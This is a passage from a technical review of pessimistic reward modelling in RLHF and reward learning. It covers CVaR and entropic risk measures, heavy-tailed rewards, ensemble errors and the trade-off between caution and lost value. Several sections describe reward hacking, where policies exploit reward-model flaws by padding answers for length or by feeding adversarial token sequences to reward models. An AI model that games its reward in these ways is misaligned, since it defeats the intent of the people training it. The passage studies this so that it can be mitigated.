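Here U is a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across five value estimates and one across three simulated annotators, and k sets the strength of the discount. On a 10-by-10 grid, the agent visited traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning agent. This is a 93.6% reduction, and the paper gives 93.7% for a related comparison. Three established methods that penalise unfamiliar actions or restrict policy changes made almost no difference.

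The simulated annotators made the problem easier than it would be in practice. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators may all be fooled by the same answer and agree about it. A version that ignored the annotators and used only the spread of value estimates gives a more informative result. On the 6-by-6 grid, it reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and the full method reduced them to almost none. Versions that measured uncertainty without discounting for it still made 13.5 to 14.8 visits, which supports the idea that a system has to act on its uncertainty, not just measure it.

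Dividing by uncertainty can also make an agent less cautious, because it moves every value towards zero and so makes bad actions look better. With k = 2 and U = 1, an action worth 10 falls to 3.3, but an action worth −10 rises to −3.3. An agent could therefore prefer a large, uncertain loss to a smaller, certain one. Whether this happens depends on the zero point of the reward, which is often arbitrary. None of the main risk measures has this problem.

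The paper's numbers raise a further doubt about what the agent learned. On the 6-by-6 grid, the average observed return is 9.1, the average true return is −4.0, and the average gap between the two is 3.2. These figures can't all be right, because the average gap must be at least the difference between the averages, which is 13.1. An agent would also get a true return of exactly −4.0 if it spent all 40 steps of an episode, at a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal or a trap.

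The 10-by-10 results support the same conclusion. The agent's 274 trap visits added about 11 per episode to its observed reward, and 80 steps subtracted at most 8. If it had also reached the goal every time, its average observed reward would have been about 13. The reported average is 1.23, so the agent seems to have reached the goal rarely, if at all. It avoided the traps, as would an agent that never moved from its starting position.

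## How far the reward posterior can be trusted

A risk measure only summarises the reward posterior, so its score is no more reliable than the posterior. In the language-model experiments, cautious rules helped against errors that varied between reward models but not against errors that all the models shared. The shape of the posterior also determines how much the choice of measure matters, and for one common shape most of the measures are nearly interchangeable.

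### When the measures agree

Suppose the posterior for the reward weights is normal. Every policy's return is then normal too, and we can write it as μ + σZ, where μ is its mean, σ its standard deviation and Z a standard normal variable. Translation invariance lets us take μ outside the risk measure, and positive homogeneity lets us take out σ. That leaves the measure's score for Z, which is the same for every policy by law invariance. If we call that score −k, the policy scores

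ρ(X) = μ − kσ

VaR and all the spectral measures satisfy these three axioms, so under a normal posterior they differ only in k. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the formula for CVaR. In terms of returns, CVaR's k is the height of the standard normal curve at the tail level's quantile, divided by the tail level. CVaR over the worst 12.5% has a k of 1.65, the same as VaR at the worst 5%, so the two rank all policies the same way.

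The entropic measure isn't positively homogeneous, and its penalty is (θ/2)σ². If more evidence halves every standard deviation, the penalty under VaR or CVaR halves, but the entropic penalty falls to a quarter. A robot using the entropic measure with a fixed θ therefore loses caution faster as it learns than one using VaR or CVaR.

Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures*, derive the same result for investments. Two investors who require the same average return choose the same portfolio, whichever spectral measures they use. This holds for normal distributions and for heavier-tailed distributions with the same elliptical symmetry, such as the multivariate Student t. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) adds that the best trade-offs between mean and CVaR are then the same as those between mean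 and variance, and that the approaches differ only when returns are skewed or otherwise asymmetric. For a robot, under such elliptical distributions, the choice of measure determines only how much average return to give up for less spread.

The robot at the edge of the uncertain ground has a very asymmetric posterior. The return from crossing has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 118.5, and the normal formula gets most of its scores badly wrong:

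| Measure | k | Score for crossing from the normal formula | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² | 0.56 | −62 | −31 |
| Half the mean plus half of CVaR at the worst 10% | 0.88 | −99 | −132.5 |
| VaR at the worst 10% | 1.28 | −147 | 0 |
| VaR at the worst 5% | 1.64 | −190 | −40 |
| CVaR at the worst 10% | 1.75 | −203 | −270 |
| CVaR at the worst 5% | 2.06 | −239 | −500 |

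The formula is too harsh for VaR and too lenient for CVaR. It also ranks VaR and the half-and-half mixture in the wrong order. Under a normal posterior, VaR at the worst 10% would be more cautious than the mixture, but here it is almost as lenient as the mean.

### Heavy tails

Some risk measures cannot distinguish between policies if very bad returns are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the bad tail of a return distribution is heavy, the average of exp(−θX) is infinite for every positive θ, so the entropic score is minus infinity. A policy that encounters a dangerous feature once then gets the same score as one that encounters it a thousand times, so the score gives the planner no reason to prefer the first.

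CVaR needs only a finite mean, and VaR needs nothing. Suppose a policy always loses at least 1, and the probability of losing more than x is 1/xᵃ. This is a Pareto distribution, and Norton and colleagues' formulas give these losses:

| a | Mean loss | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% | Entropic, any θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | Infinite |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 7.4 | 22.1 | Infinite |
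| 1.1 | 11 | 15.2 | 168 | Infinite |
| 1 | Infinite | 20 | Infinite | Infinite |

Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed rewards, and the middle rows support this. VaR is finite in every row, but only because it doesn't measure how large the worst losses are.

Sampling may hide the problem, because any finite list of returns has a finite entropic score. With a = 2 and θ = 1, a list of 2,000 draws typically gives a score of about −46, and one of 200,000 gives about −525. Each score depends mostly on the single worst draw. Scaling the reward weights to a fixed length, as Brown and colleagues do, rules out heavy tails when the policy's feature counts are finite, but many reward models have no such limit.

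### Heavy-tailed scores and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues study a different distribution, the spread of one reward model's scores across the answers a language model might write. They show that if its good tail is heavy, the KL penalty in RLHF can fail to restrain the policy. The language model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence, just as the entropic measure's adversary can lower the mean of a heavy-tailed posterior.

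Suppose the reference policy's probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy could raise the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, or the probability of scoring above 1,000,000 to 0.001%. Either change adds at least about 10 to the average score.

| Change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence if the tail were exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers score above 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
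| 0.001% of answers score above 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can get the same gain in average score with less KL divergence by favoring rarer, more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can reach any average score, however tight the limit on KL divergence. If the high scores are all errors, that policy's answers may be no better than the reference policy's. With a light tail, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average score. If, in addition, the errors are independent of the answers' true value and that value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

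Tests of open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters mostly suggested light tails. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy used the best of these 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the models are small by current standards.

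Light tails don't explain why experiments with such models still find overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that real errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value is standard normal, and the score is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value. But the highest scores nearly all come from the noisy middle range, so even extreme selection never gets the average true value above about 1. (They give this limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the noisy range, so it is 1.)

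El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a proxy is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the true value. When the error and the true value are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the true value. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly when the true value is low. Selection then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The error's tail alone therefore doesn't predict how much damage optimisation will do.

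Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. For the two heavy-tailed changes in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the less extreme change and 18.4 for the more extreme one, so the more extreme change now receives the larger penalty. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence bounds the average score for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in this example.

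They tested this by raising a small reward model's scores to powers of up to 10 to make the tails artificially heavy. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas under Rényi penalties it typically rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when a policy attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model with meaningless token sequences. However, they used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as the KL divergence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger penalty rather than from the choice of divergence.

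### Estimating the tail from a few samples

The tail of even a well-behaved posterior is hard to estimate, because CVaR at the worst 1% uses only 20 of 2,000 draws. If the returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the draws are independent, the standard error is 0.02 for the estimated mean and 0.10 for CVaR at the worst 1%. A planner that knows the posterior is normal can estimate the mean and standard deviation from all 2,000 draws and apply the normal formula for CVaR, which cuts the standard error to 0.05. The error can be much larger for heavy tails. The Pareto losses above have infinite variance when a is at or below 2, so CVaR estimates converge very slowly.

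Zhou and Yuan use this difference to separate the choice of estimator from the investor's attitude to risk. Under their elliptical model, every spectral measure has the same optimal portfolio, but the portfolios estimated from real data vary by different amounts, and a single CVaR level is generally not the most accurate choice. They use the data to choose the spectral weights that give the most precise estimate, and they stress that these weights do not describe the investor's risk preferences.

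The entropic measure is especially vulnerable when draws from the posterior's low tail are missing. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) reports that estimates of the measure can significantly understate risk even with many samples, and proposes fitting distributions that allow for the bias. For a normal posterior with θσ = 5, the exact penalty is 2.5 standard deviations and depends mostly on hypotheses about 5 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 2,000 draws is usually only about 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, so a penalty calculated directly from the draws is about 2.0, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

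Reward-model ensembles have far fewer samples. Suppose an ensemble has five members whose scores are random draws from a normal distribution. The lowest score then serves as the estimate of CVaR at the worst 20%. On average, it is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.40 below.

Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The figure comes from the formula √(2/(K − 1)) for K members with normal scores, so ten members would still leave an error of 47%, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. They compare two ways to estimate the entropic score:

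- **Average the exponentials of the members' scores directly.** This is biased towards optimism, and when β is small a single low score can dominate it. It can never give a value below the lowest member. If θσ = 5, the correct penalty is 2.5 standard deviations, but with five members this estimate can't average more than 1.16.
- **Subtract the estimated variance times 1/(2β) from the mean.** This is the shortcut they recommend for small ensembles, and it is unbiased if the scores are normal.

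The second method is still noisy, and optimisation can exploit the noise. The standard deviation of five members drawn from a normal distribution will be less than half the true value about 9% of the time. If that happened independently for each answer, a search over 64 answers would include about six whose uncertainty was underestimated by more than half. The optimiser's curse therefore affects the penalty as well as the estimated reward.

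### Errors that every hypothesis shares

More samples reduce these errors, but they don't help if the posterior leaves out the true reward. If every member of an ensemble scores answers containing a list 3 too high, those answers also score 3 too high under the mean, VaR, CVaR, the entropic measure and the worst case, because all five are translation invariant.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem about where a growing ensemble leads. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a distribution of possible training runs. Let r̄ be the average reward function over all those runs, and Rₙ the average of the n models that the developer actually trains. The argument has three steps:

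1. As n grows, the typical difference between Rₙ and r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. If two reward functions are close on the reference policy's answers, the best policies for them under the same KL penalty have similar true rewards.
3. The true reward of the policy trained on Rₙ therefore approaches that of the policy trained on r̄, at the same rate.

If r̄ is the true reward function, a large ensemble leads to the best policy under that KL penalty. But if the training runs share a bias, r̄ contains it, and a larger ensemble only brings the result closer to the biased policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest shared bias as an explanation for the reward hacks that survived Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

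A developer can't use the theorem to decide how many models to train. Step 2 involves a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β when rewards lie between −M and M. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, this upper bound is nearly five billion. The paper also has no experiments on ensembles or reward hacking.

The theorem covers only averaging, but cautious rules have the same problem. As an ensemble grows, its CVaR approaches the CVaR of the distribution of training runs, which may be far from the truth.

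Shared errors matter more when the KL penalty is weak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss of true reward depends on exp(error/β). If the reward model overrates one answer by 1 relative to another, the optimal policy favours the overrated answer by an extra factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Widening the posterior

To protect against a shared error, a designer has to add hypotheses that don't share it, and one way is to pretrain reward models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when a reward model selected an answer, models built on the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while separately pretrained models scored it noticeably lower. This gap persisted in their larger models. However, separate pretraining is expensive and doesn't remove errors that come from the preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with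 PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, they found more reward hacking than they had with an evaluator trained on the same preferences.

A second approach makes uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the data, where training tends to push the policy. They warn that other methods that don't account for distance may fail the same way.

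Uncertainty that grows with distance from the data isn't enough if the estimated reward grows faster. Suppose a linear reward model estimates that each extra hundred words is worth 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The uncertainty about an answer's reward grows with its length, but VaR at the worst 5% still rises by about 0.14 for every hundred words, so a policy chosen to maximize it will keep padding its answers. The model allows for uncertainty about how much length helps, but not for the possibility that it stops helping. A Gaussian process with a suitable prior avoids this, because it assumes that similar answers have similar rewards, and its estimates return to the prior far from the data. The designer can also add hypotheses by hand, such as one in which extra length is worth nothing beyond the range that people have judged, but this works only for flaws that the designer anticipates.

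A different problem is whether the stated probabilities are right, or calibrated. When a calibrated reward model predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer the first answer, they prefer it in 80% of such pairs. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training can give the same label to a pair that splits people 51 to 49 and a pair that splits them 99 to 1. Under the usual preference model, those splits correspond to reward differences of 0.04 and 4.6.

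They recommend recording how confident the annotators are and training with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score only when the prediction equals the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the true probability is p and the prediction is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = p. The usual logarithmic loss is also strictly proper, so most of the benefit probably comes from the more detailed labels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly suggest measuring how strong people's preferences are, arguing that standard training sets no limit on the size of the reward error.

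A model can predict preferences accurately and still have a poor reward posterior. A prediction of 50% may mean that people are evenly divided, or that the model has too little evidence to predict what they prefer, and only the second calls for pessimism. Calibration on ordinary test data also doesn't guarantee calibration on the answers that optimisation produces. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had similar test accuracy, but their scores for the policy's answers diverged as training went on. A developer should therefore check the posterior against careful human judgements of the trained policy's answers, and repeat the check after further training.

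If the check shows that the posterior is too narrow by the same factor everywhere, the correction is simple. For example, if the standard deviations of a normal posterior should all be twice as large, the designer can double k or multiply θ by four. Neither change works if the posterior is too narrow only for answers that exploit the reward model. A larger k or θ then mostly penalises answers whose uncertainty was already correct, and an exploit that gets the same reward under every hypothesis still receives no penalty.

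## What too much caution costs and how to set its level

A system that relies too heavily on its reward posterior will accept policies whose apparent value comes from a flaw in the learned reward, while one that relies on it too little will reject good but unfamiliar policies. Both mistakes are most likely where evidence is scarce. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that, under the usual model of human preferences, a person has a 27% chance of picking the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 1. A single comparison can therefore make a bad answer look good or a good answer look bad. Caution protects against bad answers that look good, but it lowers the score of an underrated good answer even further.

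### What a refusal gives up

Suppose a robot can choose between a safe policy that returns 1 under every hypothesis and a novel policy whose return has a normal posterior with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The novel policy's CVaR is −1.13 over the worst 5% of that distribution and 1.40 over the worst 50%, so the robot refuses the novel policy at the 5% level and accepts it at the 50% level.

If the posterior is right, refusing the novel policy loses 2 in reward on average. The novel policy has a 16% chance of being worse than the safe one, but when it is worse, the average difference is only about 1. Averaged over all cases, refusing avoids a loss of 0.17 and gives up a gain of 2.17.

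If selection has inflated the mean by more than 2, the robot is right to refuse. Even a small search can inflate it that much. If the 3 is a raw estimate with a standard error of 2, and the robot chose the policy with the highest estimate among four equally good candidates, the inflation averages 2.06. The right level of caution therefore depends on how wrong the designer expects the posterior to be.

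A deduction of 2 is one standard deviation here. VaR deducts that much at a tail level of 16%, CVaR at 38%, and the entropic measure at θ = 1. CVaR at the worst 5% deducts 4.13, about twice the inflation needed to justify refusal.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why some pessimism usually pays. Let V be a policy's true value, V̂ its estimated value, π* the truly best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest estimate. For any policy π,

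V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The inequality holds because V̂(π) can't exceed V̂(π̂). The sum of the first two brackets is small if at least one good policy is not badly underestimated. The last bracket can be large if even one bad policy is badly overestimated. When there are many good policies, underestimating most of them loses little. The robot has only one good alternative, so underestimating it loses the full 2.

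Buckman and colleagues multiply their uncertainty penalty by a number α between 0 and 1, and state that the best α generally lies between the extremes. But their worst-case bound never gets worse as α rises, so no value gives a better bound than α = 1. The argument for a middle value has to rest on average performance, where a smaller penalty can do better because most estimates err by less than the full penalty allows for.

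### When a KL penalty and pessimism count the same doubt twice

A KL penalty is already a form of caution about the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is the same as maximising the worst-case reward when an adversary can change the reward function within certain limits. With a penalty coefficient of β, the adversary's worst change lowers the reward of answer y by β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the policy and π₀ the reference policy.

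If β = 1 and a policy raises one answer's probability from 1% to 50% and cuts the other's from 99% to 50%, the adversary lowers the first answer's reward by 3.9 and raises the second's by 0.7. The policy's average reward falls by 1.6, which is equal to its KL divergence from the reference policy.

The limits on this adversary depend on β and the reference policy, not on the reward posterior, so the penalty is the same for a rare answer that people have judged many times as for an equally rare one that nobody has judged. Buckman and colleagues describe penalties for departing from the behaviour in the data as uncertainty penalties with a trivial measure of uncertainty. They note that such methods may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

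But an answer is often both rare under the reference policy and uncertain in reward because the data contain few answers like it. A KL penalty and a pessimistic score then both penalize it for the same lack of data. Suppose the novel option above has a 1% probability under the reference policy and the safe option has a 99% probability. The table shows how often the best policy chooses the novel option.

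| β | Posterior mean with KL penalty | Entropic score (θ = 1/β) with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.02% |

At β = 4 the choice of score hardly matters, which fits the remark by Hahami and colleagues that the mean is essentially optimal under a heavy KL penalty. Lowering β is meant to let the policy move further from the reference, but if θ equals 1/β, it also increases pessimism and makes the novel answer rarer. Hahami and colleagues mention that the two effects can be separated by using cβ in place of β for the pessimistic score and choosing c independently. If θ stays at 0.5, the novel answer's probability rises from 2.7% at β = 1 to 6.9% at β = 0.5.

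Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested the overlap directly in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly finds the answer that model scores highest among 64 samples. It then lowers those answers' scores relative to reference answers, while still requiring the model to predict the human preferences in the data. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write summaries, and another language model compared its summaries with ones written by people.

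| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward and the KL penalty each give a win rate of about 40% when used alone. Using both gives a lower win rate, as one would expect if they both correct for the same uncertainty. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward reached a KL divergence of 114 without the penalty and 11.6 with it, so a large divergence alone is not evidence of reward hacking. But the comparison covers only one small model and one level of penalty, and a weaker penalty might have combined better with the pessimistic reward.

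Theory also suggests that a KL penalty provides some of the same benefit as pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed for training grows at the same rate with plain reward estimates as with methods that add pessimism. The actual numbers can still differ a lot, because these rates leave out constant factors.

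The overlap is only partial, because the KL penalty is too small for answers that are very rare under the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) bounds the reward error on a policy's answers by a quantity that grows with √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a √(1 + χ²) of 5. Raising it from 0.01% to 50% gives 3.9 and 50. A chi-squared penalty keeps pace with this tenfold growth in the bound, but the KL penalty grows by a factor of only 2.4.

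*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) finds that if the reward is linear in a model's internal features, penalizing features that are unusual under the reference model is equivalent to planning for the worst plausible reward.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that staying close to the initial model can fail to prevent either of two errors. A rarely compared bad option can look good by chance, or a good option that the initial model already favoured can look bad. In problems with only three options, such errors give several standard methods at least about a 10% chance of ending up substantially worse than the best available policy.

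Unlike pessimism, a KL penalty limits the damage from errors that every reward hypothesis shares. Dropping the penalty makes sense only if the posterior reliably widens on unfamiliar answers.

### Methods designed to be less conservative

Penalising each answer separately is one source of excess caution. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, a method that avoids this. A reward model usually turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and multiplies these by a set of final weights. AdvPO defines a confidence region around the weights and finds the single set within it that is worst for the whole policy.

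In its simplest form, AdvPO deducts b√(ēᵀM⁻¹ē) from the average reward, where ē is the average embedding of the policy's answers, M is a matrix that summarises the embeddings in the preference data, and b sets the size of the region. Suppose two equally likely answers each have an uncertainty of 2, from unrelated directions in the weights. Penalising them separately deducts 2 from the average reward. AdvPO deducts only 1.4, because a single set of weights can't be worst for both answers.

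AdvPO also uses the average reward of a set of reference answers as a baseline, and Zhang and colleagues assume that these answers have a positive true reward on average. They base their confidence region on a theorem about infinitely wide neural networks, and they tune the region's size instead of deriving it.

The tests of AdvPO used 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and three people decided the cases where it gave a tie or its two judgments conflicted. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

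| Opponent | Assistant answers: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31%, 20% | 75%, 18% |
| The same with reference answers | 35.5%, 25% | 55%, 39% |
| Separate penalty for each answer | 36%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

AdvPO did better than every alternative, but the results don't establish that its milder pessimism was the reason. AdvPO also used reference answers, which made a large difference to its performance on summaries, and the method with separate penalties didn't use them. The tests were also small, with only 100 prompts for summaries and 200 for assistant answers.

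Another approach is to confine caution to unfamiliar outputs. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimate which next words could occur in the reward model's training data. Their method gives words outside that set the lowest possible value and leaves other values unchanged. In their tests, the reward model's preferences matched a stronger model's in 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar answers and 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar ones, which supports treating the two differently. But the method would still reject a good unfamiliar answer, even if its estimated reward were very high.

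Pessimism is also possible without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference comparisons in one step, but the model's performance may improve at first and then fall as training continues. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pessimistic version called PEPO. PEPO splits the data into equal parts and trains one policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes uncertain comparisons count for less. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it.

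Suppose three policies give answer A probabilities of 60%, 50% and 5%, and give answer B the rest. Leaving aside a correction that PEPO makes for each prompt, the lowest probabilities are 5% for A and 40% for B. After rescaling, the system answers A 11% of the time and B 89%, so a single policy that gives A a low probability is enough to make A rare.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO comes close to any policy that the data cover well. For a single prompt, the relevant quantity is

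C* = Σ π*(a)² / π_data(a)

where π* is the policy used for comparison and π_data(a) is how often answer a occurs in the data. If π* always gives an answer that makes up a tenth of the data, C* is 10. If that answer makes up only a thousandth, C* is 1,000, and an equally tight guarantee needs 100 times as much data. Ordinary DPO's guarantee depends on the worst such number over all policies, including very bad ones. PEPO's guarantee therefore protects against a bad policy that looks good, but it offers little to a good policy that is almost absent from the data.

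The proof covers only problems with a finite table of prompts and answers, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Even for one prompt with ten possible answers, 95% confidence requires 27 policies. The experiments used far fewer: three worked well for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more eventually hurt the smaller models because each policy learned from less data. Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest ensemble that still makes the estimates pessimistic.

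On a standard benchmark, PEPO beat the initial Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a method with a chi-squared penalty. The figures were 87.2% and 82.8% for Mistral-7B. The preference data came from other language models, so the chi-squared method's guarantee didn't apply. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why such small ensembles work.

### Choosing how much to deduct

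To set the level of caution, a designer has to determine how inflated the estimates are and how much risk the person wants to bear. Many methods use a conventional confidence level instead. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), for example, a system chooses the answer with the highest lower confidence bound at a stated significance level. At 5%, the novel policy scores −0.29 and the robot refuses it. The guarantee is clear, but the choice of 5% isn't based on the task.

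**The trade-off curve.** Brown and colleagues' BROIL method can plot mean return against CVaR for different values of λ, its weight on the mean. Suppose the robot spends a share q of its time on the novel policy. Its mean return is 1 + 2q and its CVaR at the worst 5% is 1 − 2.13q, so each unit of mean return gained lowers CVaR by 1.06 units. BROIL would choose the novel policy if λ is above 0.52 and the safe one if it is below. The curve is most useful when it bends sharply, so that giving up a little mean return raises CVaR a lot. Here it is a straight line, so the trade-off is the same everywhere and the curve doesn't help choose a point on it. The curve is also computed from the posterior, so it can't reveal that the mean is inflated.

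Suppose the novel policy exploits a flaw with probability p, in which case it is worth −L, and is otherwise worth 3 on average. A robot that maximizes the mean should accept the policy only if p is below 2/(3 + L). This threshold is 15% if an exploit would lose 10, 1.9% if it would lose 100 and 0.2% if it would lose 1,000. The designer needs only rough values for p and L to apply this rule, which maximizes the mean under a posterior that allows for exploits. If the posterior already includes those losses, making the robot more cautious because the stakes are high counts the harm twice.

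A designer can measure the owner's attitude to risk by asking what guaranteed return would be as good as the robot's novel policy. If the answer is 2, the owner accepts a deduction of 1 from the policy's mean return of 3. That is half a standard deviation, which corresponds to CVaR at about the worst 70%. But the owner answers assuming that the stated mean and spread are right. The designer should apply this deduction in addition to any correction for errors in the posterior, because even an owner who is indifferent to risk needs protection from an inflated mean.

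**Held-out human judgements.** A developer can measure the inflation by training policies in the usual way, recording each one's posterior mean and standard deviation, and having people judge the results carefully. Suppose the judged values average 1.5 below the posterior means, and the standard deviations are all about 2. The right correction is 0.75 standard deviations, or CVaR at about the worst 53%. With this correction, the novel policy scores 1.5, so the robot accepts it. With 100 judged policies and gaps that vary with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2.

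This is the best basis for correcting ordinary errors, because it measures how optimisation has affected the estimates. It requires expensive judgements, and people may make the same errors as the reward model. It is also weak evidence about disasters. If one policy in a hundred is disastrous, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, so the designer still has to consider the stakes.

The learned reward model's score is not a reliable guide to how much caution to use. Zhang and colleagues chose among four sizes for AdvPO's confidence region by checking that uncertainty stopped growing and that average reward on held-out prompts was high. In their experiments with human preferences, they had only the learned reward for the second check, so that check could not detect overestimated rewards.

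### How questions lower the price of caution

More information narrows the posterior, and a cautious score then deducts less. Suppose each answer from the owner gives an independent estimate of the novel policy's return, with a standard error of 2. If the posterior mean stays at 3, CVaR at the worst 5% rises as follows:

| Answers received | Standard deviation | CVaR at the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
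| 0 | 2.00 | −1.13 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

After four answers, the robot accepts the novel policy, even though its risk measure hasn't changed. If the policy is in fact bad, the answers will tend to lower the mean instead, and the robot will keep refusing it.

A cautious robot gains much more from asking questions than one that maximises the mean. Learning the novel policy's exact value would gain 2.17 on average for a robot that would otherwise refuse the policy, compared with 0.17 for one that would otherwise accept it. But CVaR can make a robot avoid information, as it did for the cleaning robot with the magazines. Even with perfect information, the robot here would fall back on the safe policy 16% of the time, so its CVaR would be 1, the same as if it refused without asking. Any penalty for asking would then make asking score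 worse than refusing. A designer should therefore use a standard other than CVaR to choose questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows a designer a small set of reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour, instead of asking her to write one herself. It chooses questions by how much the robot expects to learn from the answers. In the paper's example, Alice is training a flight-booking assistant. Her reward function picks the right flight in training but leaves out her dislike of overnight flights. The assistant can discover this by asking her to compare a reward function that selects a $6 overnight flight with one that selects an $8 daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike and she chooses the second, avoiding the overnight flight is worth at least $2 to her.

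The expected information from a question is

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | true reward) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer. The second subtracts any unpredictability that would remain if the robot knew the true reward. If Alice is equally likely to prefer either flight and answers reliably, the question yields one bit of information. If she would be guessing, it yields nothing.

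Questions with only a few options can reveal preferences among behaviours that are not the best available, unlike a single choice from a long list. Mindermann and colleagues found that after only five such questions, chosen at random, the system performed better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions for how informative they would be worked better still. However, the answers came from simulated people who made errors in exactly the way the system assumed. The system also planned with the posterior mean, so the experiments don't measure how much the answers reduce the reward lost to caution.

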